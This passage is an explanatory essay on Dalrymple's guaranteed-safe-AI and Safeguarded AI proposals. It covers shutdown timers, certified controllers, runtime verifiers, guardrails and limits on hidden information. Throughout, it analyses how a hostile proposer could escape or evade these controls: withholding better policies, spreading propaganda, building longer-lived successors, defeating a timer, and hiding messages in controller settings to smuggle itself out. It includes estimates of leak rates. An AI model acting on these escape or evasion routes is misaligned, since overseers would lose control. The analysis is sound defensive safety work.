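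Dalrymple's reply, also in his collected comments as davidad, distinguishes several ways propaganda could arise. The boxed AI cannot argue people into anything while it proposes a policy, because the only argument they accept from it is a proof that a much smaller controller meets the specification in the world model. Such a proof makes no claims about what people should value. People discuss values earlier, while drafting the specification, and the AI assistants that help them should be no smarter than humans.

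Dalrymple accepts that a policy could still spread propaganda after deployment if someone misused the system. They could replace the uncertainty about human behaviour with a detailed model of how the nervous system responds to language. The boxed AI would still output only factual proofs, but the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. He treats this as a problem of controlling who builds such systems. He expects that, without such tampering, the penalty on divergence and the uncertainty about people would steer the search away from propaganda.

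Anything the AI does to achieve its goals will have countless knock-on effects on the future. The commenter could not see how to define the divergence measure so that it would allow those effects and still forbid propaganda.

The list gives no formula for divergence, so it doesn't answer the objection, though part of the objection has a plausible answer. If divergence compared the exact position of every object, almost any action would count as a vast change after a few weeks, because small disturbances grow. If it compared the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as the number of blackouts or the share of households with electric cars, most small disturbances would cancel out. Charging a battery at three o'clock would barely affect the divergence, while swinging an election would noticeably increase it. But somebody has to choose the broad outcomes, and propaganda that changed what people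 thought about a question no one had included would go unnoticed, just as the diesel fumes did.

Another participant gave an answer they admitted was indirect. The plan already requires governments to agree on what the AI will do, and machines may run much of the economy by the time the plan is possible, so the AI might have little need to persuade anyone. A time limit would also make it less likely that any plan the AI proposes would involve changing people's values. These are reasons to expect less propaganda from an indifferent AI, but they don't protect against a hostile one that would choose propaganda for its own purposes.

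### A timer in place of an off switch

Time limits are the last part of the August scheme. Researchers have found it hard to design an AI that leaves its off switch alone. An AI that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to get them to press it. Dalrymple replaces the switch with a timer that shuts the AI down at a fixed time whatever it does, so the AI has no human decision to influence.

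He had worked out the arithmetic in an earlier post. Suppose a task lasts τ steps and the reward at each step lies between a minimum r and a maximum R. When the time is up, an AI that has not shut down loses

C × τ × (R − r)

where C is a constant greater than 1. The task itself can never make a difference of more than τ × (R − r). So if any policy is certain to shut down on time, the best policy fails to do so with a probability of at most 1/C, since a higher probability would cost more than the whole task could earn. For the battery, let the reward be between 0 and 1 in each of the year's 8,760 hours and set C to 1,000. The penalty is then 8.76 million. A 0.1% chance of staying on has an expected cost of 8,760, which is all that the battery could have gained.

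The score does not depend on what happens afterwards. When a commenter asked what would stop the AI from persuading people to ignore the timer, Dalrymple answered that it would have no reason to, unless training had given it a goal other than the intended one. He relies on formal verification to rule out such a goal.

A timer also reduces the value of power, because any benefit from seizing control has to come before the deadline. Dalrymple's example is a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to try. It might still protect itself. If it could secure itself against interference in two minutes, and it thought the chance of someone switching it off early was more than 20%, using two of its ten minutes to do so could be worthwhile.

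Readers found other gaps. One pointed out that the robot might trade with agents that have longer horizons. It could build a successor that gathers resources for years, and promise those resources to someone in exchange for help with the laundry now. Dalrymple accepted this and added it to his list of caveats. Another reader doubted that an AI could be certain it had shut down, and thought it might leave something behind to make sure. Dalrymple replied that if the penalty were not set too high, the tiny gain in certainty would not justify building a successor. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that an AI that finished its task with half a day left would have no better use for the time than pursuing tiny gains.

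The length of the limit matters, and the figures given for the top-level policy vary widely. Dalrymple's December 2022 post mentions decades. Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation he proofread, give a week as an example, with perhaps a minute for the narrow agents that carry out small tasks. In a comment, Dalrymple suggested that the top-level policy would run for a matter of days before human operators decided whether to deploy it again. In the timer post he conceded that any time horizon and set of abilities that were enough to save the world would also be enough to take control of it. The timer is therefore less convincing for the top-level policy, which matters most, than for the laundry robot.

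A deadline also gives the proposer a new freedom. If the battery's score covers one year, a policy that wears out the cells by 31 December can score as well as one that leaves them in good condition. The operator can prevent this by requiring healthy cells at the end of the year. In general, though, somebody has to specify the condition in which the AI must leave the world, and the proposer can use up anything they forget to include.

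### Four meanings of "bounded"

Writers on this subject use "bounded" to mean several different things, and readers can easily credit one of them with the benefits of another.

A task is bounded in Dalrymple's sense if it is practical to find a plan that achieves the highest possible score. A delivery driver who has to visit ten towns and return home has 1,814,400 possible routes, counting each route and its reverse as one. A computer can compare them all and find the shortest, but nobody could compare every possible way of running a national economy. The cap and the other limits are meant to make a task more like the delivery round, so that the search can reach the highest score and stop.

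A proof that a plan is close to the best is a different kind of bound, and it doesn't require finding the best plan. Suppose a solver proves that no certified battery policy can score above 0.977. B scores 0.975, so it is within 0.002 of the best possible score. A rule that accepted only policies within 0.005 of the proven ceiling would admit B and reject C, which scores 0.968. With a margin of 0.01, C would also pass. Such a proof limits how much of the score a proposer can withhold, and the margin determines how much of the residual choice remains.

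The shutdown timer limits which events count towards the score. It does not limit how good a plan must be or how hard the AI searches for one, so an AI can still optimise very hard for ten minutes.

The term "bounded optimality" is older than any of these proposals. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian used it for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. For example, a battery controller on a slow chip that must respond within a second may do best with a crude rule, because a program that calculated the ideal response would finish too late. The crude rule is then bounded optimal, although a faster machine could often make better choices. The limit comes from the hardware, and a better chip would let the program optimise harder. Bounded optimality therefore offers no protection from a proposer that produces extreme and dangerous plans.

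Kolly and Segerie list more limits for the narrow agents that carry out a plan. An agent might have to stay within one part of its surroundings, work at one level of detail, or respect the boundaries of people and organisations. Several policies might have to agree before any action is taken, as in triple-redundant aircraft controls. These limits restrict what a deployed agent can affect, and engineers can impose them without knowing how the proposer found the plan.

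### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Dalrymple's scheme limits the AI but still has it maximise a score. The performance part of the score is capped, but the penalty on divergence keeps rewarding ever smaller side effects, and the AI chooses the policy with the highest total. A strong optimiser will find any flaw in the divergence measure, which is how C beat B.

In their 2024 work on aspiration-based designs, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors give the AI a target, which they call an aspiration, instead of a quantity to maximise. The aspiration might be that the expected value of some measure falls within a given range. At each step the algorithm considers the highest and lowest values still attainable and chooses actions that keep the target within reach. Many actions usually do this, so the designers can favour cautious ones, such as those with smaller or less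 variable effects.

For the battery, the aspiration could be a 97% to 98.5% chance of meeting the cost target. A is above this range and D is below it, which leaves B and C. A cap would have allowed A, since it treats everything above 98% alike. An AI that has to land in the range has no reason to gather more power once it can reach it, and overshooting is often a sign that it has gathered more than it needed. This is a reason to rule out A even though nobody minds if costs stay low.

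An aspiration stated in terms of expected values has loopholes too. A lottery that runs A with 96% probability and D otherwise has a 97.9% chance of meeting the target, so it satisfies the aspiration although neither A nor D does on its own. The supplementary safety criteria would have to rule out such lotteries.

The larger difference is who makes the remaining choice. Heitzig and his co-authors describe an algorithm that the acting AI itself runs, so its designers decide how it uses its freedom. In guaranteed safe AI the proposer is opaque, and nobody knows what algorithm it follows. The checker could verify that a submitted policy hits the target range, but B and C would both pass, and it could not verify that the proposer had chosen between them out of caution. To get the benefit of an aspiration, people, or a program they trust, would have to make the cautious choice from a list of candidates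 that the proposer would still write.

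## 2024: the ARIA gatekeeper and the guaranteed safe AI paper

In early 2024 Dalrymple's ideas became Safeguarded AI, a research programme into which ARIA put £59 million over four years, according to *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The Open Agency Architecture had been a plan for ending the danger of an AI catastrophe. Safeguarded AI kept that as a distant aim, but its first goal was to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, certified AI that performed better than existing systems and coped better with shocks. Dalrymple wanted a field in which full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Electricity was an obvious candidate, since balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3.

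ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. In the first, researchers would develop a common language for world models and specifications, and a program to check certificates. The second, which ARIA later dropped, was machine learning, including the training of certified controllers. In the third, teams would build working systems for industry.

### From a frontier model to a certified controller

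ARIA uses the name "gatekeeper" for a workflow that lets an AI system act only after a trusted program has checked its certificate. In Dalrymple's thesis, the workflow starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers make several copies of the model and train each for a different job.

Some of the copies help people write the specification and the world model. One discusses risks and benefits with stakeholders and drafts changes to the specification. Others question experts, read scientific papers or fit models to data, and draft changes to the world model. A version control system, like the ones programmers use, records every change, and people review each one. Dalrymple would limit these copies to roughly human ability, which should make it harder for them to hide a flaw from the reviewers.

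Another copy becomes the battery's controller and may be far more capable than any person. Developers train it by trial and error and make proofs about it easier to find, for example by compressing it into a smaller network. A further copy, which may also be superhuman, searches for a certificate. If this verifier finds conditions in which the controller breaks the limit, such as a cold evening with two power lines down, the developers can add them to the training data and continue training. Once the search succeeds, a formally verified proof checker tests the certificate, and the operator can deploy the controller.

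The copy being trained and the copy that looks for proofs share the proposer's role here. People decide what the training rewards, but if the run stops at the first controller to be certified, the policy it produces depends partly on its starting point, which is an untrusted model. Compression probably discards much of what the frontier model learned, but the certificate gives no evidence about what remains.

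In a revised thesis of August 2024, Dalrymple allowed that full proofs might be out of reach. He added a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation whose answer becomes reliable as it runs for longer. This could have let the proposer choose the random numbers. Suppose the true probability of a blackout is 5 in 10,000 a year, five times the limit, and the evidence is a simulation of 10,000 random years. The chance that the simulation shows no blackouts is about 0.7%, so a proposer that could pick its own random numbers would need only about 150 attempts, on average, to find such a run. Dalrymple therefore requires the random numbers to match a public source, as he had for the lotteries in his bargaining scheme, so the proposer gets only one attempt.

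### One new victim in 10,000

Dalrymple illustrates a safety specification with a limit on the harm that an AI controller causes. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P( ∃v : Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) and not Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ) < 1/10,000

where v is a person and ω is one complete way of settling everything unknown, such as the weather and the equipment faults of the coming year. For each ω, the world model gives two histories, one in which the AI runs the battery and one in which it does nothing. The specification limits the probability that at least one person comes to harm in the first history and not in the second.

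Out of a million equally likely versions of the year, somebody comes to harm in 300 without the AI. With the battery policy, somebody comes to harm in 200, but in 150 of those every victim would have been harmed anyway. That leaves 50 years with a new victim, half the limit of 100, so the policy passes. Another policy might cut the harmful years to 120 but produce a new victim in 110 of them. It would fail, although it prevents more harm overall.

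The limit therefore protects people from the AI's interference, but it allows many different policies. A controller that does nothing meets it, and so does one that could have prevented the other 300 harmful years and chose not to. A policy that rescues people in one district and neglects another also passes, since the people it neglects would have come to harm anyway. The number of victims doesn't matter either. The formula uses only the probability that there is at least one, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring a single engineer counts the same as a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring a whole town.

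People could close some of these gaps by adding limits, such as a much lower one for accidents with more than ten victims. Each new limit would shrink the set of certified policies, but the specification would still be a list of outcomes to avoid, and policies that avoid them all can differ in everything else.

### Task success and the sociotechnical gate

In Dalrymple's proposal, people also specify task success, with help from the same copies that help them specify safety. His general form for a certifiable property sets a lower limit on a probability as well as an upper one, so an operator could demand proof that the battery has at least a 98% chance of meeting its cost target. Policy D, with its 60% chance, would then fail, while A, B and C would pass. Such a requirement limits how much performance a proposer can withhold, if people know what level to ask for.

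He suggests using bargaining solutions to guide training when objectives compete. He had already worked out a rule for two parties, but the thesis doesn't commit the programme to a particular rule.

Dalrymple leaves the last decision to what he calls the "sociotechnical gate", in which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications and make a go/no-go decision about every new deployment, release or publication. The certified bounds help them judge whether the expected benefits exceed the risks. He included the gate because he was concerned that the wrong people might write the specification, since a method for making AI satisfy arbitrary specifications would work just as well for ones that ignore the people affected. A separate danger is that a proposer exploits the gaps in a good specification. To counter this, he plans tools that let people review sample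 runs of a policy, search for failures as an attacker would, and write new specifications where the old ones fall short.

In the August revision Dalrymple renamed this work "sociotechnical integration" and moved it into the first technical area so that several academic groups could pursue it in the open. ARIA then invited proposals on quantitative bargaining and on how people could collectively choose specifications, risk thresholds and conditions for success. The programme offered £3.4 million, and ARIA funded six teams with backgrounds ranging from economics and law to practical philosophy.

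### A yes or no to one candidate

A go/no-go decision compares one policy with not deploying it. Suppose that B saves £10 million a year and its side effects cost £1 million, while C saves £9 million and its diesel fumes cost £7 million. B has a net benefit of £9 million and C of £2 million. People who could choose between them would take B, but people shown only C would approve it because its benefits exceed its costs.

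The gate can still keep stakeholders from ending up worse off than they would be without the AI, as far as they can foresee the effects. For example, if the fumes cost £12 million, C would do more harm than good, and stakeholders who knew about the fumes would reject it. Stakeholders who choose from a list of policies can also get the best one on the list.

They could reject C and hope for a better policy. If they would go without a battery for the year unless one arrived, rejecting C makes sense only if they put the chance of receiving a policy as good as B above 2/9, or about 22%. They don't know that B exists, and a hostile proposer has no reason to submit it.

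Dalrymple's plan does include a stricter comparison. The controllers from the machine learning area were supposed to beat uncertified baselines on both performance and resilience, and he looked for applications that already had a working method to compare with. If the grid's existing software had a net benefit of £5 million, C would fail. An acceptable policy must therefore be at least as good as what engineers can already do. But the comparison doesn't measure how much better the proposer could have done, and that difference is likely to be largest where AI is furthest ahead of the engineers.

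The reviewers may not see the policy at all. Dalrymple mentions that parties who distrust each other could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A foreign government could confirm that a controller meets an agreed limit while its owner keeps the design secret. This would help with treaties, but a government that learns only that a policy passed cannot ask for a better one.

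Poor certified policies would also weaken the political case for the programme. Dalrymple wants rival AI developers to agree to use powerful AI only inside certified systems, and he models their decision as a two-player game. He assumes a 50% chance of a disastrous accident with mainstream AI and a 0.6% chance with certified AI. If both players choose certified AI, each gets 0.66 on a scale where 1 means winning the race without an accident. A player who switches to mainstream AI alone gets 0.51, so neither gains by switching.

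These figures assume that ending the danger takes ten years and that certified AI meanwhile delivers about 17% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under his formulas, cooperation over ten years is worthwhile even if certified AI delivers no value in that time. If ending the danger takes 14 years, cooperation is barely worthwhile at 5% of the value (0.504 against 0.500) and not worthwhile at zero (0.478 against 0.499). In that narrow range, a proposer could undermine the agreement just by submitting safe but nearly useless policies.

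### Certifying one action at a time

The workflow so far certifies a whole controller before anyone uses it. Dalrymple also describes a runtime version, taken from the "black-box simplex architecture" that Usama Mehmood and colleagues published in 2022. In this version, an advanced controller runs the battery without any proof about its overall behaviour, and a simple backup controller is designed only to return the system to a safe state. Before every action, a verifier must show that the backup could very probably still reach a safe state after that action. If the verifier doesn't show this in time, the backup takes over.

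Suppose that the grid is safe when the battery holds at least 30 megawatt-hours (MWh), and that the backup can recharge the battery by 20 MWh an hour. The verifier allows an action only if the backup could then restore the safe level within an hour. The battery now holds 40 MWh.

| Requested action | Charge afterwards | After one hour of backup | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge by 20 MWh | 60 | 80 | Allowed |
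| Discharge by 25 MWh | 15 | 35 | Allowed |
| Discharge by 30 MWh | 10 | 30 | Allowed |
| Discharge by 35 MWh | 5 | 25 | Refused |

The safety argument works by induction. At the start, the backup can restore a safe state. At each later step, either the verifier shows that the backup will still be able to do so after the next action, or the backup takes over from a state that the previous check showed it could recover from. Nobody has to understand the advanced controller, and the verifier only has to check the situations that arise. In the August revision, Dalrymple sees this limited checking as a particular advantage where checking every possible case in advance would take far too long.

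But the AI now gets to choose every hour among the actions the verifier allows. In the table, it can do anything between charging by 20 MWh and discharging by 30 MWh. It could keep the battery at 10 MWh all year, always one hour of recharging away from the safe level. Even if the verifier allowed only two actions each hour, the AI could choose among 2⁸⁷⁶⁰ courses over the year's 8,760 hours. It could also wait for news, such as an election result or a heatwave, before deciding which course to follow.

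A hostile controller could take as much risk as the verifier permits every hour, so the verifier can allow each action only its hourly share of the yearly limit, about 1 in 88 million.

The backup protects only against dangers covered by the definition of a safe state. Running the diesel plant on a winter evening does not make a blackout more likely, so the verifier would allow it every evening and the backup would never step in. Sociotechnical review is also harder. Stakeholders can simulate a fixed policy before they approve it, but if the advanced controller keeps learning or its owner replaces it, the simulations no longer match the controller in use.

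### What the May 2024 paper leaves open

In a May 2024 paper, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others formally defined a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification assigns the policy a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies "in some permissible set". These values could rank policies, since B's blackout probability is lower than A's, but the definition requires only that each value be permissible. It includes a single policy and doesn't cover how that policy was selected.

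Their examples suggest they would put much of the task into the specification. A household robot's specification includes cleaning rooms and fetching things, and a data centre's includes allocating computing power efficiently. For self-driving cars they propose a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. It might put avoiding collisions first, then lane markings, then the passengers' comfort. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, a rulebook can rank two acceptable journeys, though rules of equal priority can still leave ties.

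How much the specification leaves to the AI depends heavily on the task. When an AI translates a program from one language to another, the new program has to do the same thing as the old one, so the AI chooses only how to write it. When an AI designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, two plans might both meet the paper's specification but give the rain to different countries. The choice between them could matter more to those countries than anything else.

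The definition of harm in the paper's appendix could cover some of this. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what would normally happen. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a resident's utility is 0.6 under policy C and 0.9 under B. With a default of 0.5, submitting C does not harm the resident, because 0.6 is above the default. With a default of 0.8, submitting C instead of B harms the resident.

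The default therefore determines whether withholding a better policy counts against the proposer. With a high default, the safety specification would cover part of the choice left to the proposer, but the verifier would have to know that an alternative like B was possible. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and do not apply it to the choice of policy.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also suggests certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Dalrymple had already wanted time limits so that stakeholders could change course. The paper adds that proofs over short periods are easier and more reliable.

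### Provable hardware and a probabilistic guardrail

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who worked on the May 2024 paper, had published a more physical version of the idea in *Provably safe systems* in 2023. Attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting weaknesses in the hardware it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs to begin with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, whose compliance follows from the laws of physics. Engineers would build larger systems from these parts, and the proof for each system would use the proofs for its components.

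Dalrymple and colleagues write that early results could include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area. A login rule leaves little to choose, because it determines who gets in. The DNA synthesiser still lets its user make any sequence that the rule permits. These devices can restrain an AI whatever policy it proposes, but they do not help to choose between battery policies that all stay within the restraints.

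Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary programs, which an AI could write directly or extract from a trained network. This could do more to expose the choices left to the AI, because engineers might notice a line of code that starts the diesel plant at six every evening but would probably miss the same rule spread across thousands of numerical settings. The approach works only if the program is short enough for someone to read, and an AI trying to hide the rule could write confusing code.

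Bengio's approach relies on theories that an AI learns from data. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe his 2024 proposal, a neural network estimates how probable each theory of the world is, given the evidence, and its estimates should approach the correct probabilities with more training. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (August 2024), by Bengio and co-authors, proposes using such theories in a guardrail at run time. For each action an agent proposes, the guardrail searches for a theory that is plausible given the evidence and assigns the action a relatively high probability of harm. The system uses that probability as its bound on the risk and can reject the action if the bound is too high.

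The caution matters when theories disagree. Suppose theories with a combined probability of 95% predict no blackout from some action, and one with a probability of 5% predicts a 1 in 500 chance of a blackout. The average risk is 1 in 10,000, exactly the battery's limit. If the guardrail still treats the pessimistic theory as plausible, it uses 1 in 500 and rejects the action. A credal set gives similar protection, but people audit the models in it, whereas here the data determine which theories remain plausible.

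Like the runtime verifier, the guardrail can refuse an action but does not pick one, so the agent can choose any action that passes. In February 2025 Bengio and his co-authors extended the idea to a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations, answer questions with probabilities, and have no goals of its own. They suggest it could support human researchers or act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would also leave the agent to choose among the actions that pass.

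A system without goals might make more difference as the source of the candidate policies, because it has no reason to prefer the diesel plant or to hold back B. But people would then have to trust that the training had produced a system without goals, and guaranteed safe AI was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

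## 2024: bounding the information a choice can carry

A proposer could hide a message in the last digits of a controller's settings, which a cap on the score and a penalty on side effects hardly constrain. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023) treats such messages as an escape route. A superintelligent AI in a secure data centre might work out where it is and use its plans to smuggle out a copy of itself or instructions to an accomplice. His main remedy is to limit the complexity of the plans that people take out, and to score complex plans lower, so that no plan could hold a message as large as a superintelligence.

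Length is the easiest kind of complexity to check. A file of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so it can't carry more than k bits of hidden information. If the battery's controller has 10,000 settings of 32 bits each, it fills 40 kilobytes. If the operator accepts only controllers with 1,000 settings of 8 bits each, the file shrinks to one kilobyte. That is far too small for a copy of a frontier model, but it can still hold about 160 words of plain text.

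Dalrymple combined the limit with physical measures. Guards would keep anyone from getting close enough to the machines to help the AI, and the hardware would erase its contents if somebody broke in. The software would run deterministically, so nobody outside could signal to the AI through irregularities in the machine's behaviour. He thought these measures together were roughly sufficient. A civilisation that wanted more safety could wait until it was practical to run the AI under encryption.

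One critic of complexity penalties pointed out that an AI can manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no length, so a short plan can still be harmful. The critic doubted that reducing any single simple quantity always makes a system safer, and expected a strong penalty to remove helpful behaviour too. Policy B, for instance, might need more than a kilobyte. A limit on length counts the bits that make a controller useful along with any that hide a message, so a better limit would count only the bits that the proposer was free to choose.

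### Taking the choice away

Dalrymple described how to do this in a discussion that began with *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post from September 2024 on whether simple, proven code could keep the AI in a car within safe limits. One participant raised steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. A second replied that a hidden message is useful only if somebody outside can recognise it, so the gate should be able to recognise it too. This isn't true if the sender and the recipient share a secret key, because the message then looks like random digits to everyone else. But the second participant also wanted a guarantee that outputs are as simple as possible, and thought Dalrymple would be interested.

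Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, replied that he was already thinking about the problem and listed five remedies, starting with the one for the easiest case. None of them requires anyone to recognise a message.

Suppose policy B works equally well whether charging starts at midnight, one, two or three o'clock, and whichever rack charges first in each of the battery's eight pairs of identical racks. That gives 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 versions of the policy.

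The best case is a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The operator could demand the cheapest starting hour and the lower-numbered rack first in every pair. If the proposer has to prove that exactly one schedule meets these requirements, it can't encode anything in the schedule. It can still refuse to submit one, or choose when to submit it. With a fixed delivery date, it could choose only whether to submit, which is one bit. The certificate could also hide a message, but the operator only needs to know that the checker accepted it, so the certificate can stay inside the box.

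When a specification has only one solution, the people who write it make the whole choice, and they can make it badly. When the world model had no variable for air quality, the penalised score also produced a single highest-ranked policy, which was policy C with its diesel plant.

Sometimes solutions differ only in how they are written down or how their parts are numbered. Dalrymple would convert them all to one standard form. A trusted program could rewrite every schedule so that the lower-numbered rack charges first, which would reduce the 1,024 schedules to four. Neural networks need the same treatment, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. The order of the units in a 100-unit layer could carry about 525 bits. Sorting the units by a fixed rule removes this freedom.

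Sorting doesn't deal with the last digits of the settings, because changing a digit changes the controller's behaviour slightly. The operator could round the digits off, but only before the certificate is produced, because the proof has to cover the rounded controller.

Where a standard form is too hard to compute, Dalrymple would keep the solution in the box and only let people ask it questions, such as "next action please". Before asking a question, a person must prove that all equivalent solutions would give the same answer. An operator could ask how much total power the battery should draw at two o'clock, because the answer doesn't depend on the order in which the racks charge. Nobody could ask which rack charges first, or what the controller's 5,000th setting is.

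### Counting the options that remain

Most real problems have many solutions that behave differently, so people can't treat them as equivalent. Dalrymple would then try to prove an upper limit on the number of such solutions. If the proposer can pick one of N distinguishable options, its choice can carry at most log₂ N bits, the capacity of the channel. Picking one of B's 1,024 schedules can carry up to 10 bits, or up to 2 bits if the schedules are merged into four classes by starting hour.

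Dalrymple wanted a very low limit on this capacity and suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable. The recipients he had in mind were people, insecure computer systems, and machines that synthesise biological sequences. At that rate, a hidden message grows by 730 bits a year, or about 15 words of plain text. The Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long, and a proposer would need just over four years to leak it.

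A limit of 2 bits a day is strict by the standards of grid control. A daily choice among three options for a battery (charge, hold or discharge) carries about 1.6 bits. If an AI makes the same choice freely every hour, its choices can carry 38 bits a day. Certifying a fixed policy in advance leaks much less information than certifying actions one at a time, because the proposer chooses only once. If the operator accepts a new policy every 30 days, the limit lets the proposer choose among 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) policies each time.

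The proof has to cover every certified policy, including those that no search has found. This is easiest if people restrict the form of the policies beforehand, for example by allowing only four starting hours. The operator then can't use any better policy that starts at another time, such as half past two.

A proposer could also choose policy C without exceeding Dalrymple's daily limit, since picking one of the four policies takes only 2 bits.

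### Sampling instead of choosing

When there are too many options to tightly limit the information a choice can carry, Dalrymple would not let the proposer pick one deliberately. A trained policy would instead sample from the correct behaviours, with a public source of certified random numbers determining each draw. If the policy samples evenly, the result carries no message, however many options there are. The aim is to prove that the sampling is nearly even.

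He suggested doing this with entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for variety during training. Entropy measures how spread out choices are. Always starting at midnight has an entropy of 0 bits, and choosing among four hours with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If the four hours perform equally well, the variety reward makes choosing them with equal probability the best strategy. If one hour performs better, the policy chooses it more often, but not always.

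A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, is a neural network whose training has a similar effect. It builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. In the battery example, this is like 1,024 litres of water running through branching pipes, with 256 litres going to each starting hour. Each later junction, which corresponds to a pair of racks, splits its water in half, until one litre reaches each finished schedule. If one schedule had a reward of 3, it would receive three times as much water as the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning would send all the water to the schedule with the highest reward.

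In another comment, Dalrymple considered a malicious AI that encodes harmful messages in irrelevant details of engineering designs. He expected enough GFlowNet training to penalise both long descriptions and heavily biased sampling among equally complex solutions, and thought this would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One way to penalise length is to halve a design's reward for every extra bit. A controller with a particular 20-bit message attached would then be sampled about a million times less often than the same controller without it.

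Sampling evenly from the certified policies removes the proposer's influence, but the average certified policy may be bad. If 900 out of 1,024 certified policies run the diesel plant, an even draw has an 88% chance of picking one that does. The result also depends on how people group the policies. If the 900 are all variants of one plan, and the other 124 are variants of nine other plans, an even draw among the ten plans has only a 10% chance of picking the one that runs the diesel plant.

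Dalrymple suggested measuring a policy's effects on the world with a similar comparison, between the futures the AI brings about and those in which its goal would have been met anyway. He was answering the worry that an AI might lock the world into whichever course seems least harmful, which would restrict the future far more than an acceptable level of risk requires.

Suppose that half of all possible years pass without a blackout when there is no AI, and that each of two parties wins the local election in half of those years. An AI that prevents blackouts and leaves the election alone matches the blackout-free years exactly, so its divergence is zero. If it also fixes the election, the divergence is one bit. Unlike a comparison with the status quo, this measure doesn't penalise the AI for reaching its goal. But it can reward bad habits. If the diesel plant ran in 90% of the blackout-free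 years, using a battery to prevent blackouts without the plant would have a divergence of 3.3 bits, against 0.15 bits for preventing them while running the plant every year.

### An average limit and a limit on every outcome

Dalrymple hoped to prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distribution the proposer samples from and the centre of all correct behaviours. This centre, or Fréchet mean, is the distribution closest on average to all of them. For the 1,024 schedules, it is the uniform distribution.

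Write P(x) for the probability of schedule x in the even draw and Q(x) for its probability under the proposer's policy. The KL divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂( Q(x) / P(x) )

which is the average, over the schedules that the proposer actually produces, of how many times more likely it has made them, in bits. A proposer that always submits the same schedule has made it 1,024 times more likely, so the divergence is 10 bits, the same as the channel capacity. If it avoids half the schedules and samples evenly from the rest, the divergence is one bit.

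The divergence limits hidden messages. Suppose the proposer samples schedules from a different distribution for each message it might send. The average information a schedule gives about the message equals the average divergence of these distributions from their mixture. Their average divergence from any other distribution, including the centre of all correct behaviours, is at least as large. So if the divergence from the centre is at most 2 bits for every message, a schedule carries at most 2 bits about the message on average.

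An average can hide rare and serious exceptions. Imagine a larger family of a million schedules, one of which an accomplice would take as the signal to attack the grid. An even draw produces it with probability p = 0.000001. Let q be its probability under the proposer's policy. The smallest divergence that allows q comes from scaling all the other schedules down by the same factor, and it is

q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

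For q = 0.068, the signal is 68,000 times more likely than before, a log ratio of about 16 bits. It occurs 6.8% of the time, so it adds 1.09 bits to the average. The other schedules become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.09 and brings the total to one bit. A limit of one bit on the KL divergence therefore allows a one-in-a-million event to happen nearly 7% of the time.

A limit on the largest ratio is much stricter. If no schedule may be more than twice as likely as in the even draw, a limit of one bit on every schedule, then the signal has a probability of at most two in a million. The probability of any event made up of many schedules can also at most double, because it is the sum of their probabilities.

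| Limit | Highest probability if the limit applies to the average | Highest probability if it applies to every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.86% | 1.07 in a million |
| 1 bit | 6.8% | 2 in a million |
| 2 bits | 12.8% | 4 in a million |
| 10 bits | 55% | 1,024 in a million |

The KL divergence suits Dalrymple's purpose of limiting message length, because a long message needs many bits on average. It gives little protection against a single rare choice that would be disastrous. Protecting against that would require a limit on the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, which Dalrymple's comment doesn't mention.

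### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had studied a limit of this second kind in 2015 and presented the work at a workshop the following year. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would probably take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them instead of always taking the best one. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution if it uses the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it uses the top 1%.

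A quantilizer drops the actions below its threshold and divides the probability of the others by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If damage is never negative, the expected damage also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, if the schedules that grid engineers normally choose cause an average of £1,000 of unforeseen damage a year, a quantilizer that picks from their best 10% causes an average of at most £10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage is, which matters for harms like diesel fumes that the specification omits.

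A quantilizer therefore has a largest-ratio limit of log₂(1/q) bits, which is one bit for the top half and 3.3 bits for the top 10%. Taylor also proved that no strategy does better under this restriction. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* considers this result more important than the general idea of keeping an AI close to a safe policy. Developers already do something like that when they train chatbots on human ratings and penalise the KL divergence from the original model. But the commenter notes that if people know only that the safe policy has a limited expected cost, and not which actions are costly, they can't do better than a quantilizer.

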